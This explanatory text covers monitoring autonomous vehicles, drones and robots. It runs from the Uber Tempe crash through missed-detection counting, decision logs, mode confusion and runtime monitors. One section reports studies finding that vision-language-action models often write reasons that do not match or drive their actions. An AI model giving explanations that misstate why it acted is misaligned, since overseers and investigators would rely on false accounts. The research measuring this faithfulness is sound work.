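The seconds before the pause mattered more than the pause itself. Uber capped braking at 7 m/s² and limited its increase to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation from those limits suggests that braking immediately instead of pausing would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 35 miles an hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

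In a simulation, Uber found that its software of September 2018 would have identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and stopped the car in time. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Both companies had an interest in the result, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

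### What a live observer would have concluded

Suppose that someone elsewhere had been watching one of the car's signals live, with no delay.

*Location and speed* would have shown a car in the right-hand lane, at or just under the 45 mph limit. The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds for a planned right turn, but an observer who knew about the pedestrian might have thought it was reacting to her.

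The *fault reports* were clean throughout, so an observer would have concluded that all was well.

The *forward video* was a poor guide to both the scene and what the other sensors received. It shows nothing of the woman until about two seconds before the impact, when first her shoes and then the rims of the bicycle's wheels appear. The radar had detected her more than three seconds before that. When police drove the same car along the road four nights later, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) before the impact site. The NTSB investigators also found the road much easier to see at night than the video suggests.

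The raw lidar and radar data contained reflections from something crossing the road. A trained observer watching the data on screen might have had five seconds' warning, which is little time to notice a patch of points, identify it and stop the car remotely.

An observer who read the labels and predicted paths would have seen a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object beside the car's route, with nothing in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before the impact. Plotting only the positions from the same detections would have shown one object moving sideways towards the car's lane. The changing label was also a warning, but to judge how serious it was, the observer would have needed to know how often labels changed on uneventful drives.

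Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the *decision state* was to follow the route and turn right at the next junction. It then changed to a plan to steer around an object. If the car had sent this signal once a second, news of the emergency would have arrived between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before the impact. The *control signals* showed no hard braking or swerving, just as they would on a clear road.

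### The camera that faced the operator

Video from a camera that Uber had fitted facing the operator showed a problem long before the crash. The NTSB analysed the video of the whole trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

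The video shows which way she was looking, but her phone was out of the camera's view, so the video can't show what she was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported events to the test system, but the tablet's log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

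Uber's managers could have watched such video at any time. They told investigators that they made random spot checks, but infrequently and usually after a report that someone had broken a rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. Uber recorded a check only if it found a violation, so the share of checks that found one is unknown. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's video before the crash.

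Watching five minutes of video per operator each week would have taken each supervisor in Tempe about 80 minutes, since the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* lists 254 operators and 16 supervisors there. Five minutes is enough to spot an operator who looks down almost eight times a minute, as the operator in the crash did beforehand, because the behavior will appear in nearly any clip.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. Uber also removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber left Volvo's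 emergency braking on. It limited the tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and to 25 miles an hour.

### How to count missed detections

The investigators in Tempe knew who had been on the road, but nobody has a full list for an ordinary drive. To count a detector's misses, a developer first needs a reference, which is a better record of what was there than the detector's own.

Software then matches the detections to the reference. *LFA* (2026), which describes a program that flags a detector's likely errors, uses a common rule. It pairs each detection with the reference object of the same class that it overlaps most, and accepts the pair if this ratio is at least 0.5:

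overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

Any reference object without a matching detection counts as a miss. Suppose the reference box around a pedestrian is 60 pixels wide, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap by 40 pixels and together span 80, so the ratio is 40 / 80 = 0.5, which just passes. If the detector's box is 30 pixels too far to the right, the ratio is 30 / 90 = 0.33, and the pedestrian counts as missed even though the detector found roughly the right place.

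Under a matching rule that requires the correct class, the woman in Tempe would count as missed the whole time, because the software never classified her correctly. A rule that ignored classes could count her as detected for most of the 5.6 seconds before the crash. A miss rate therefore means little unless its publisher also gives the matching rule.

The timing of missed detections also matters. A miss rate of 10% could mean that every object disappears from one image in ten, which tracking software can handle, or that one object in ten is never detected. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Misses are seldom random, because a truck that blocks the view in one image usually blocks it in the next.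 If a detector did miss 10% of objects at random in each image, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. Misses are regular enough that *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) describes a model trained to predict which vehicles a lidar detector will miss.

### Relabelling recordings

The most direct reference is a recording in which people have drawn a box around every object they see, but even careful labellers miss some objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used image sets, with at least 11 people judging each object. Experts checked a sample of one set, KITTI, which contains street scenes filmed from a car. They found that the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects and the new labels still missed 11.6%.

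Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together, and KITTI's original labellers had left some regions out on purpose. Among clear objects at least 40 pixels high, the number missing from KITTI was 2.4% of the number originally labelled.

These gaps can make a detector look better than it is, because people and detectors tend to overlook the same things. For example, if a street has 100 visible objects and the reference lists 59, a detector might find 55 of those and 10 of the other 41. Its measured miss rate would be 4 out of 59, or 7%, but it would have missed 35 of the 100 objects.

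Thorough labelling is slow. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found that drawing a box around a pedestrian in KITTI took an average of 44 seconds by the quickest method. Their most careful procedure took 104 seconds to place each box and another 125 seconds of people's time to check it. At those rates, a ten-minute drive with one labelled image per second and five pedestrians per image would take 37 hours to label by the quickest method and 190 by the most careful.

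In the same 2025 experiments, the cheapest check introduced several hundred new errors, and low-quality procedures added more errors than they removed. Software that searched for likely label errors saved time but missed up to 66% of them. Labelling can also be automated. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) shows automatic labels for some objects that people had overlooked, but also incorrect labels, such as "dining table" for a different object.

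Relabelling also can't recover what the sensor didn't record. Someone labelling the forward video from Tempe would have drawn the first box around the woman two seconds before the impact. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, has the same problem with lidar. Its labels leave out any vehicle that returned fewer than five laser points, so a detector may not be penalized for missing a distant car. This gap was found because the simulator separately records where every vehicle is, and no such record exists for a real road.

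### Comparing sensors

Two detectors that use different sensors can serve as a check on each other. Software can do this during a drive to raise an alarm, but the comparison can also give an estimate of how many objects both detectors missed. The method is older than computers. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an estimate of fish numbers in a Danish fjord in 1896. In the simple form given in *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), it is:

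total ≈ (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both lists

Suppose the camera software detects 80 pedestrians on a drive, the lidar software detects 70, and 56 are on both lists. The lidar software found 56 of the camera's 80, or 70%. If it also finds 70% of all pedestrians, its 70 detections imply a total of 100. The two lists together contain 94 different people, so both systems missed about six.

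The estimate assumes that a pedestrian missed by one sensor is no harder for the other to detect. If 20 more people are standing behind parked vans, where neither sensor can detect them, the three counts and the estimate of 100 stay the same, but the true total is 120, including 26 people missed by both sensors.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a method for estimating the true number of actions taken by AI software agents from incomplete logs. When losses were random, the method's 95% range contained the true count about 95% of the time. When losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the three logs could not capture, the range contained the true count only 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning. Errors in deciding which entries referred to the same event also spoiled the estimate.

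A third signal makes it possible to estimate how reliable each signal is. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, studied lane-keeping systems, which show the driver whether they detect the lane markings. They had 39,800 seconds of driving from 13 car models and no record of when the markings were really hard to detect. For each second they noted three yes-or-no signals:

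- whether the dashboard reported the lane as not detected
- whether a separate vision system had low confidence in the lane line
- whether the driver steered unusually hard in the next three seconds

Three such signals can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: how often the markings are hard to detect, and how often each of the three signals is right when the markings are hard to detect and when they are not. By this method, the dashboard reported only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to detect, against 80% for the separate system. In seconds when the driver was not in control and the separate system had low confidence but the dashboard gave no warning, the car's side-to-side movement over the next three seconds varied about 60% more than when the two systems agreed.

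The calculation assumes that the three signals make their errors independently. It uses seven numbers to estimate seven unknowns, so no data are left to test that assumption. If the same glare blinded both the car's camera and the separate one, the calculation would overestimate the accuracy of both. In half of the episodes in which the separate system had low confidence, the dashboard never reported a problem. This simpler count doesn't depend on the assumption.

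### Watching from outside

Roadside sensors can detect people hidden from a car's own sensors. *CoInfra* (2025) describes a case in which a light pole and signs blocked a driverless shuttle's view of a pedestrian, but sensors mounted above the road detected the person. Further analysis of the shuttle's own recordings could not have revealed the pedestrian. In the hardest roundabout scenarios, the vehicle's sensors alone scored 33 to 46% on a measure of how complete the view of the scene was at critical moments. Adding the roadside sensors raised the score to between 86 and 100%.

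Outside sensors also miss things. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) reports on a fixed lidar at a New York junction, which its developers had to test against hand-labelled boxes. Its detector scored 90 for cars but only 60 for pedestrians on average precision, a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed and false detections. If neither the car nor the roadside lidar lists a pedestrian, that is better evidence of an empty crossing than the car's list alone, but the lidar's check is weaker for pedestrians, who are most at risk, than for cars.

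Developers also choose sensors by cost. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, rate fixed cameras as the cheapest option and give roadside lidar a range of up to about 100 metres. *2.5D Object Detection for Intelligent Roadside Infrastructure* (2025) notes that roadside systems typically use single cameras to save money, and that 3D detectors that work well on vehicles often do badly with a view from above. Drones can view a junction from directly above without any installation, and researchers had used them as reference sensors by 2020, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). But Salah and colleagues point out that drones have limited flight time, wind distorts their measurements, and airspace rules restrict flights near busy roads.

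Uber's test loop in Tempe was 11.2 miles long. If each lidar had an unobstructed view of 100 metres of road in both directions, covering the loop would have taken about 90 of them. An outside reference is therefore practical for a junction or a test track, but not for every street a fleet uses.

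## Decision state: modes, plans and stated reasons

Even a complete list of detections doesn't show what a machine is going to do about them. Suppose that at 10:42:10 the inspection drone brakes, and a second later it is hovering about 4 metres short of the insulator. At least four decisions could produce that motion:

- The inspection plan includes a stop to photograph the insulator.
- An operator has ordered the drone to hold.
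- The perception software has lost the conductor, and hovering is the fallback.
- The planner has found a branch in the way and is working out a route around it.

Position, speed and motor commands would be the same in all four cases. If 95 of the last 100 hovers at insulators were for photographs, an observer can guess that this one is too, but nothing in the hover itself makes that more or less likely. The drone's next move may show why it hovered, because a drone that has taken its picture flies on, but an operator may need to act before then.

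Winfield and colleagues set out three questions for accident investigators: what happened, why it happened, and what to change. Investigators can answer much of the first from location and body state, but they usually need a record of the decision to answer the second.

### What a decision record can contain

If the branch was the cause, the drone's log could include these entries (the values are invented):

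| Record | Example entry | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | HOLD | which set of rules is controlling the drone |
| Goal | reach the far end of span 14 | what the drone is trying to achieve |
| Planned path | hover, then pass the branch on the left | what the drone should do next |
| Rejected alternatives | pass on the right, cost 4.4 (chosen path 4.2) | how close the choice was |
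| Suppressed action | climb 5 m, blocked by height limit | what the drone would have done without the limit |
| Confidence | branch, 0.62 | how strongly the software rated its own conclusion |
| Reason | obstacle ahead | what triggered the decision |

A reader can use the planned path to calculate another residual, the distance between the path the drone planned and the one it flew. As with motor commands, a close match doesn't show that the plan was good.

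The planner's costs for the two routes, 4.2 and 4.4, are nearly equal, so a slightly different image might have sent the drone to the right. A log of only the chosen path would not show this. Storing every alternative takes a lot of space, though. A planner that scores 200 paths ten times a second, with 20 points per path and 12 bytes per point, produces 480 kilobytes a second, almost ten times the rate of PX4's default log. Keeping only the best three paths cuts that to about 7 kilobytes a second.

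When software suppresses an action, as Uber's did with braking in Tempe, the action does not appear in the control signals, so the software has to log the suppression separately. Confidence values need to be checked against results. If only 40 of 100 decisions that the software rated at about 0.6 were right, readers should treat 0.6 as 0.4.

### When a log can prove that a fault occurred

Suppose a warehouse robot enters a mode called HOLD either when an operator orders it to stop or when its perception software fails, and resumes when the problem has passed. If its log contains only the entries HOLD and RESUME, a reader can't tell from the log whether perception failed.

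There is an exact test for whether an observer can infer a machine's failures from its log. The documentation of a software library from FAU, a German university, traces the test to a 1995 paper by Sampath and four colleagues. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath et al., 1998) describes a machine that goes through a sequence of events, some of which never reach the log. Failures are among the missing events, and an observer has to infer them from the logged ones.

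A fault is diagnosable if there is some number *n* such that, whenever at least *n* events follow the fault, every possible history that would leave the same log also contains the fault.

The warehouse robot fails this test. Compare two histories:

- perception failure, HOLD, RESUME
- operator's command, HOLD, RESUME

Both histories produce the log HOLD, RESUME. If each history also included a thousand ordinary stops ordered by an operator, or any other number, the two logs would still be identical, and a reader couldn't tell which history contained a failure. Someone who knew from other sources that one hold in fifty came from a perception failure could estimate that a log of 200 holds included about four such holds, but couldn't identify them.

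Small changes to the log make the fault diagnosable:

| What the log stores | After a perception failure | After an operator's command | Diagnosable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD and RESUME | HOLD, RESUME | HOLD, RESUME | no |
| the same, with a cause code | HOLD (perception), RESUME | HOLD (operator), RESUME | yes, at the first entry |
| the same, with each operator command | HOLD, RESUME | COMMAND, HOLD, RESUME | yes, at the first entry |

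If the log stores operator commands but no cause codes, a HOLD with no command before it must have come from perception. This inference is valid only if no commands are missing from the log, because a missing command would make an ordinary stop look like a failure.

A cause code is simpler to read, but it relies on the robot's own software to make the diagnosis. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) points out that a fault the observer can record directly is trivial to diagnose. However, the robot's software can write "perception" only when it detects the failure. If the camera software overlooks a person and reports nothing wrong, the robot does not enter HOLD or log a code. And if developers carelessly make "operator" the default cause, a new kind of failure will appear in the log as a human decision.

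A fault can also be diagnosed without a code if it changes what happens later. In a small example from FAU, one event is not enough to tell whether a machine has failed, but two in a row are. Suppose the warehouse robot logs each waypoint it reaches, operators never order more than one hold between waypoints, and a robot with failed perception always stops again before the next waypoint. The log HOLD, RESUME is then ambiguous, but HOLD, RESUME, HOLD proves that perception failed.

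*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, separates faults that an observer can detect within a fixed number of steps from faults that an observer will detect eventually. A robot might always log SERVICE NEEDED after a failure, but any number of normal-looking entries could come first. An investigator can use that entry a month later, but it is of little use to an operator, who does not know how long to wait before concluding that the robot is healthy. Even a fixed limit is measured in events rather than seconds, so the three entries in the waypoint example could take a minute or a whole shift.

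### Mode confusion

People can misread an accurate log entry. Mode confusion means being wrong about which mode a machine is in or what it does in that mode.

Mode names are one cause of confusion. On multi-rotor drones that run ArduPilot, Alt Hold mode keeps the height steady but lets the wind carry the drone sideways, while Loiter holds both height and position. An operator who reads "Alt Hold" and expects the drone to stay in place has misunderstood the mode, even though the label is correct. If the inspection drone were 8 metres from the conductor and drifting towards it at 1 metre a second, the operator would have eight seconds to notice before it hit.

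Another cause is a control or display whose meaning depends on the mode. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 struck a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, and 87 people died. The pilots could set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and display window. French investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the rate they needed. The display distinguished the two modes, but not clearly enough for a busy crew.

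Operators can also lose track of the mode when a machine changes it by itself. A drone may leave HOLD and start flying home because its battery is low, while its operator still thinks it is waiting for an order. If the log records the time of the change, the previous mode and the trigger, an investigator can work out what the operator should have known, but not whether the operator noticed the change. On a live screen, a description of the next action ("will drift with wind", "will fly home in 20 seconds") is harder to misread than a mode name.

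### Models that write out their reasons

A learned policy may have no mode to report beyond "policy running". Some newer policies do produce text that looks like a record of their decisions.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motion. Developers train it first on images and text from the internet, then on recordings of robots or cars. A reasoning VLA writes some text before it acts. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. It receives an image and an instruction such as "turn on the stove", and writes a few sentences about where the objects are and what to do next. It then produces ten actions of seven numbers each, for movement, rotation and the gripper, before starting again with a new image and new text.

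Driving models work similarly. NVIDIA's Alpamayo writes one sentence, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then computes a path for the car.

It is tempting to treat that sentence as the reason for the stop. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The model computes the action partly from the text.
2. The action is the one that the text describes.
3. The meaning of the text affects the action, so a different reason would have led to a different action.
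4. The cause named in the text made a difference. Without the pedestrian, both the text and the action would have changed.

If all four are true, the text explains the act reasonably well. Each can fail separately.

The design of the model settles the first premise. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, left one driving model, OmniDrive, out of their experiments because its planner doesn't use the text at all. In most reasoning VLAs the text is an input, but so are the images. If *r* is the written reasoning, the signals run

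*s* → *r* → *u* and also *s* → *u*

and the direct route can carry most of the influence. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define the strictest form of faithfulness as having no direct route, so that the images affect the action only through the text. That is a lot to ask of one sentence, which can't contain the exact shape of a curve or the distance to a kerb. A weaker standard is more practical: the text should determine the choice of manoeuvre, even if the images supply the details.

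### Does the action match the text?

Manalu and colleagues compared the direction given in each model's text with the side on which its planned path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes (93%). Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 (46%), which is no better than chance. The measure may explain part of Alpamayo's low score, since a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right can still end up further right. But at the median, Alpamayo's paths after "left" and "right" ended only 1 centimetre apart, compared with 7 metres for AutoVLA.

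Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, ran a similar check on DeepThinkVLA's gripper. When the text stated an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved the right way in 9% of cases and the wrong way in 15%. In the other 76% it moved by no more than 2 millimetres. Many of those cases may be harmless, because a robot can write "grasp the bowl" while its arm is still moving towards it. The wrong movements are harder to dismiss as harmless. After text about releasing an object, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

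A robot can also state a correct plan and then take the wrong action. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model whose written plans were right every time on familiar tasks. Most of its failures came from actions that didn't carry out the plan, such as picking up the cream cheese when the text named the soup.

### Does the text cause the action?

Even a perfect match would not prove the third premise, because a pedestrian in the image could lead a model to write "slow down" and, separately, to brake. Experimenters test for a causal link between the text and the action by keeping the images the same, replacing the text, and measuring how the action changes.

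Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested ORION, a driving model whose text and actions had agreed 74 to 100% of the time, and found that its text influenced its driving, but not through the text's meaning. They took text that the model had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. At 82% of steps, the model then planned to travel less far over the next three seconds, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 81% of steps and 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original text.

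Any change of wording may disturb a model a little, so Manalu and colleagues also measured the effect of a paraphrase and subtracted it:

effect of meaning = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

A shift here is the average distance between the old planned path and the new one. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. These are the results in metres:

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced by filler | Decision altered | Cameras blanked |
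|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing the decision did. Yet AutoVLA's direction matched its text 93% of the time, so a close match is poor evidence that the text determines the direction. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the text made almost no difference, but altering the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres, about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

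Nguyen and colleagues found a stronger effect in Alpamayo 1.5. When they inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the model drove 20 metres less in six seconds than it did without the text. They ran the test in a simulator whose images differ from the real video Alpamayo was trained on, which probably made the model rely more on text, and they describe their effect sizes as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real driving. Both groups found that the meaning of the text matters in this model. How much it matters depends on how clear the images are.

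The same experiments show that when the text does govern the action, false text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it used its own text. With the inserted text, it also crashed in three of four trials when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, but it never crashed when a stopped car filled the lane.

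For robot arms the results at first seem to conflict. Trinh and colleagues replaced the names of objects in DeepThinkVLA's instruction, its reasoning, or both, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated attempts in each condition:

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 97.3% |
| correct | wrong object | 76.5% |
| wrong object | wrong object | 11.5% |
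| wrong object | correct | 59.3% |

When the robot received the wrong instruction, correct reasoning text raised its success rate from 11.5% to 59.3%, so the content of the text clearly affected the robot's behavior. Trinh and colleagues had predicted in writing that success would end up 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, but it was 38 points below.

Karnik and colleagues tested the same model and found that altering or removing its text had no clear effect on success. The model succeeded in 86% of 100 attempts with its own text, 87 to 91% when they inverted one kind of statement in the text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text.

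The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference, because text seems to matter most when the images leave the goal open. Trinh and colleagues picked tasks in which one scene allowed ten different goals, so only words could determine which one to pursue. In three other groups of tasks, where the scene revealed more about the goal, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. An experiment with 100 attempts could easily miss an effect of that size.

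### Removing the named cause

To test the fourth premise, Manalu and colleagues digitally erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and ran the model again on the edited images. The new text never mentioned the erased object as if it were still there. This is encouraging because it suggests that the models don't simply write stock phrases.

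The paths were less consistent. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move right to avoid a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but the planned path stayed roughly the same. The original explanation described a real truck and matched a sensible manoeuvre, so an investigator who read only the original log would have had no reason to doubt it.

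### A byproduct that may still be useful

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, make the general objection that written reasoning is a byproduct of training and doesn't govern the driving. They trained versions of one model with different inputs and scored their plans over three seconds:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| with reasoning | 92.56 |
| without reasoning | 92.58 |
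| without reasoning or camera images | 92.92 |
| with reasoning, but without the car's speed, past path or route | 54.56 |
| with reasoning, after a contradictory decision replaced its own | 92.39 |

The model drove as well without cameras as with them, so it was mostly extending the car's recent path. Its text could describe a pedestrian correctly even when the pedestrian had no effect on the plan. In every sample Song and colleagues checked, mirroring the recorded past path from left to right reversed the planned turn, but the text still gave reasons for the original direction.

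The objection is right about some models, including this one and ORION, but not all, given how Alpamayo 1.5 and DeepThinkVLA responded to changed text. Training appears to make a difference. Alpamayo 1.5 had extra training to make its actions match its text, and Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1, which didn't have that training. Whether a stated reason explains anything therefore needs testing for each model and again after each update.

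Defenders of written reasoning can also reply that the text may be useful as a warning even if it doesn't influence the action. If a model misreads a scene, the same error may show up in both its text and its driving, and software can check the text before the car moves.

Karnik and colleagues built such a checker. It takes in the images and the unfinished text, and predicts whether the reasoning will be correct. Its predictions matched a separate AI judge's verdicts in 89% of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 85% for DeepThinkVLA. About 24% of Alpamayo's texts were wrong. The checker flagged 86% of these and 10% of the correct ones, so roughly 73% of its flags were correct.

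These figures measure how well the checker finds bad text, but the reply also depends on bad text predicting bad driving. Suppose a car fails in 20% of scenes with wrong text and 7% of scenes with correct text. Failure is then nearly three times as likely when the text is wrong, so a flag is worth an operator's attention. If the car fails in 10% of both, a flag doesn't help predict failure, however accurate the checker is. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation across 13 models between answering questions about causes in a scene and planning accurate paths. That is discouraging, but it is a comparison between models, and a single model could still drive worse in the scenes it describes wrongly.

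The best evidence for a practical benefit comes from correcting the text. When Karnik and colleagues used their checker to steer Alpamayo 1.5 towards better reasoning, its collision rate in 300 difficult simulated scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about its grip from 69% to 90%, but its success rate stayed at about 78%.

A checker that reads only the text would also miss the failures Wu and colleagues described, in which the plan was right but the action was wrong. In their solution, the model proposes several action sequences, a simulator predicts the result of each, and a second model picks the one that best fits the written plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. The mismatch between plan and action is another residual, with the written plan as the prediction, and a large mismatch is a reason for concern whether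 or not the text governs the action.

After an accident, an investigator could apply the replacement test to a single decision. Suppose a learned policy was flying the inspection drone, and the log contains the sentence "hold to photograph the insulator". The investigator first reruns the policy with the stored images and its original text to confirm that it reproduces the hover. The investigator then replaces the text with a paraphrase, and finally with "the path is clear, continue". If the policy still outputs a hover with that last text, the logged sentence doesn't explain why the drone stopped. The test requires the original images, the exact version of the model and any random numbers it used, so the investigator can't check the sentence if the log keeps nothing else.

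## Alarms computed from telemetry

An operator looking after twenty drones can't read six signals from each one as they arrive, so many systems use a runtime monitor. This is software that reads telemetry during operation and gives a verdict or raises an alarm. It can check rules written in advance, check whether signals that should agree do, or compare signals with patterns learned from earlier runs.

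### Written rules

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as an alarm when the battery falls below 20%. Rules about behaviour usually also involve time, for example "after a stop command, the robot stands still within two seconds". Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for such rules. It combines comparisons like "distance ≥ 2 m" using "and", "or", "not" and time operators such as "always" and "eventually".

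Software can turn such a rule into a number, its robustness. The number is positive if the signals kept the rule and negative if they broke it, and its size is the margin:

- For "distance ≥ 2 m", it is the distance minus 2.
- For "always A", it is the smallest value of A over the period, and for "eventually A" the largest.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two values, and for "A or B" the larger.
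- For "not A", it is the value of A with the sign reversed.

Suppose a warehouse robot must always stay at least 2 metres away from people, and four readings one second apart put the nearest person at 5, 3.1, 2.4 and 2.9 metres. Subtracting 2 metres from each reading gives margins of 3, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9 metres. The robustness is the smallest margin, 0.4 metres, and because it is positive, the verdict is "safe". If the third reading had been 1.8 metres, the robustness would have been −0.2 metres and the monitor would have raised an alarm. Robustness can also reveal a change in behaviour before the robot breaks the rule. If it shrinks from 1.5 to 0.4 metres over a month, the robot has started to pass people more closely.

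Some rules give a robot time to comply, so a monitor cannot always judge immediately whether the robot has kept them. One example is the rule "whenever a person is within 3 metres, the robot slows to 0.5 m/s or less within two seconds". If a person comes within 2.4 metres and the robot's speed over the next two seconds is 1.2, 0.8 and then 0.4 m/s, the robot has only just kept the rule. After one second, the monitor could not yet have told whether the robot would keep it. An alarm under this rule can therefore sound up to two seconds after the robot should have started to brake.

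The robot may also break a rule between readings. If the distance can change by at most 1.4 metres a second, a person at 2.4 metres in one reading and 2.9 metres in the next, a second later, could have been as close as (2.4 + 2.9 − 1.4) / 2 = 1.95 metres in between. So the "safe" verdict above, which holds at the four readings, may not hold for the whole four seconds.

A more serious weakness is that the monitor takes the distance from the detection list. Suppose the four readings refer to someone across the aisle, and the detector misses a second person crouching behind a pallet 1.2 metres from the robot. The true robustness is −0.8 metres, but the monitor reports 0.4 metres and "safe". If the detector lists nobody, the monitor would report an infinite margin, because the smallest value of an empty list is infinity by the usual mathematical convention.

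A developer can add a rule that the detector must have produced a list within the last fifth of a second. This catches a crashed detector or a broken connection, but not a working detector that misses someone.

Rules can also apply to detections. In Tempe, a rule that no object may change its label more than twice in two seconds would have raised an alarm at least 2.7 seconds before the impact, but someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

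### Consistency checks

A residual test compares a signal with a model's prediction, but a monitor can also compare any two signals that describe the same thing. It can check the camera's detections against the lidar's, a "landed" state against the barometer, or a planned path against the raw lidar points to see whether the path runs through something solid. This works without knowing the true state of the world, because the monitor only has to detect that the two signals can't both be right.

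Working sensors also disagree sometimes. Suppose a delivery robot's camera and lidar disagree about a pedestrian in 2% of images for harmless reasons. At 15 images a second, a monitor that raised an alarm at every disagreement would raise 1,080 false alarms an hour. If it waited for five disagreements in a row, it would raise a false alarm by chance about once in 5,800 hours, and the wait would delay real alarms by only a third of a second.

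Like missed detections, though, disagreements are seldom random. A parked van that blocks the lidar for two seconds, for example, produces 30 in a row. A developer has to measure how long disagreements last on uneventful trips and use that to set the waiting time, but a longer wait also delays real alarms.

Agreement between two signals is weak evidence that they are correct if both come from the same source. Checking that the planned path avoids every listed object can reveal a planner that ignores detections. But the check will still pass if the detector missed a pedestrian and left them off the list, because the check and the planner use the same list.

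A monitor can compare a learned policy's plans with each other, even if the policy has no separate modules to compare. Many policies output a sequence of future actions, carry out the first part and then compute a new sequence. The end of the old sequence and the start of the new one cover the same moments, and a method called STAC measures the difference between them. A large difference suggests that the policy has no stable plan.

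STAC has not worked well in later comparisons. These usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that the monitor flagged and the share of successful runs that it did not flag. Random guessing scores 50%. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measured an average of 68% for STAC over five robot tasks. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, measured between 51 and 58% with three other policies in simulation. One reason is that a policy may switch between two good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Another is that a policy may stick to a bad plan, for example by reaching for the wrong object throughout.

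### Learned detectors

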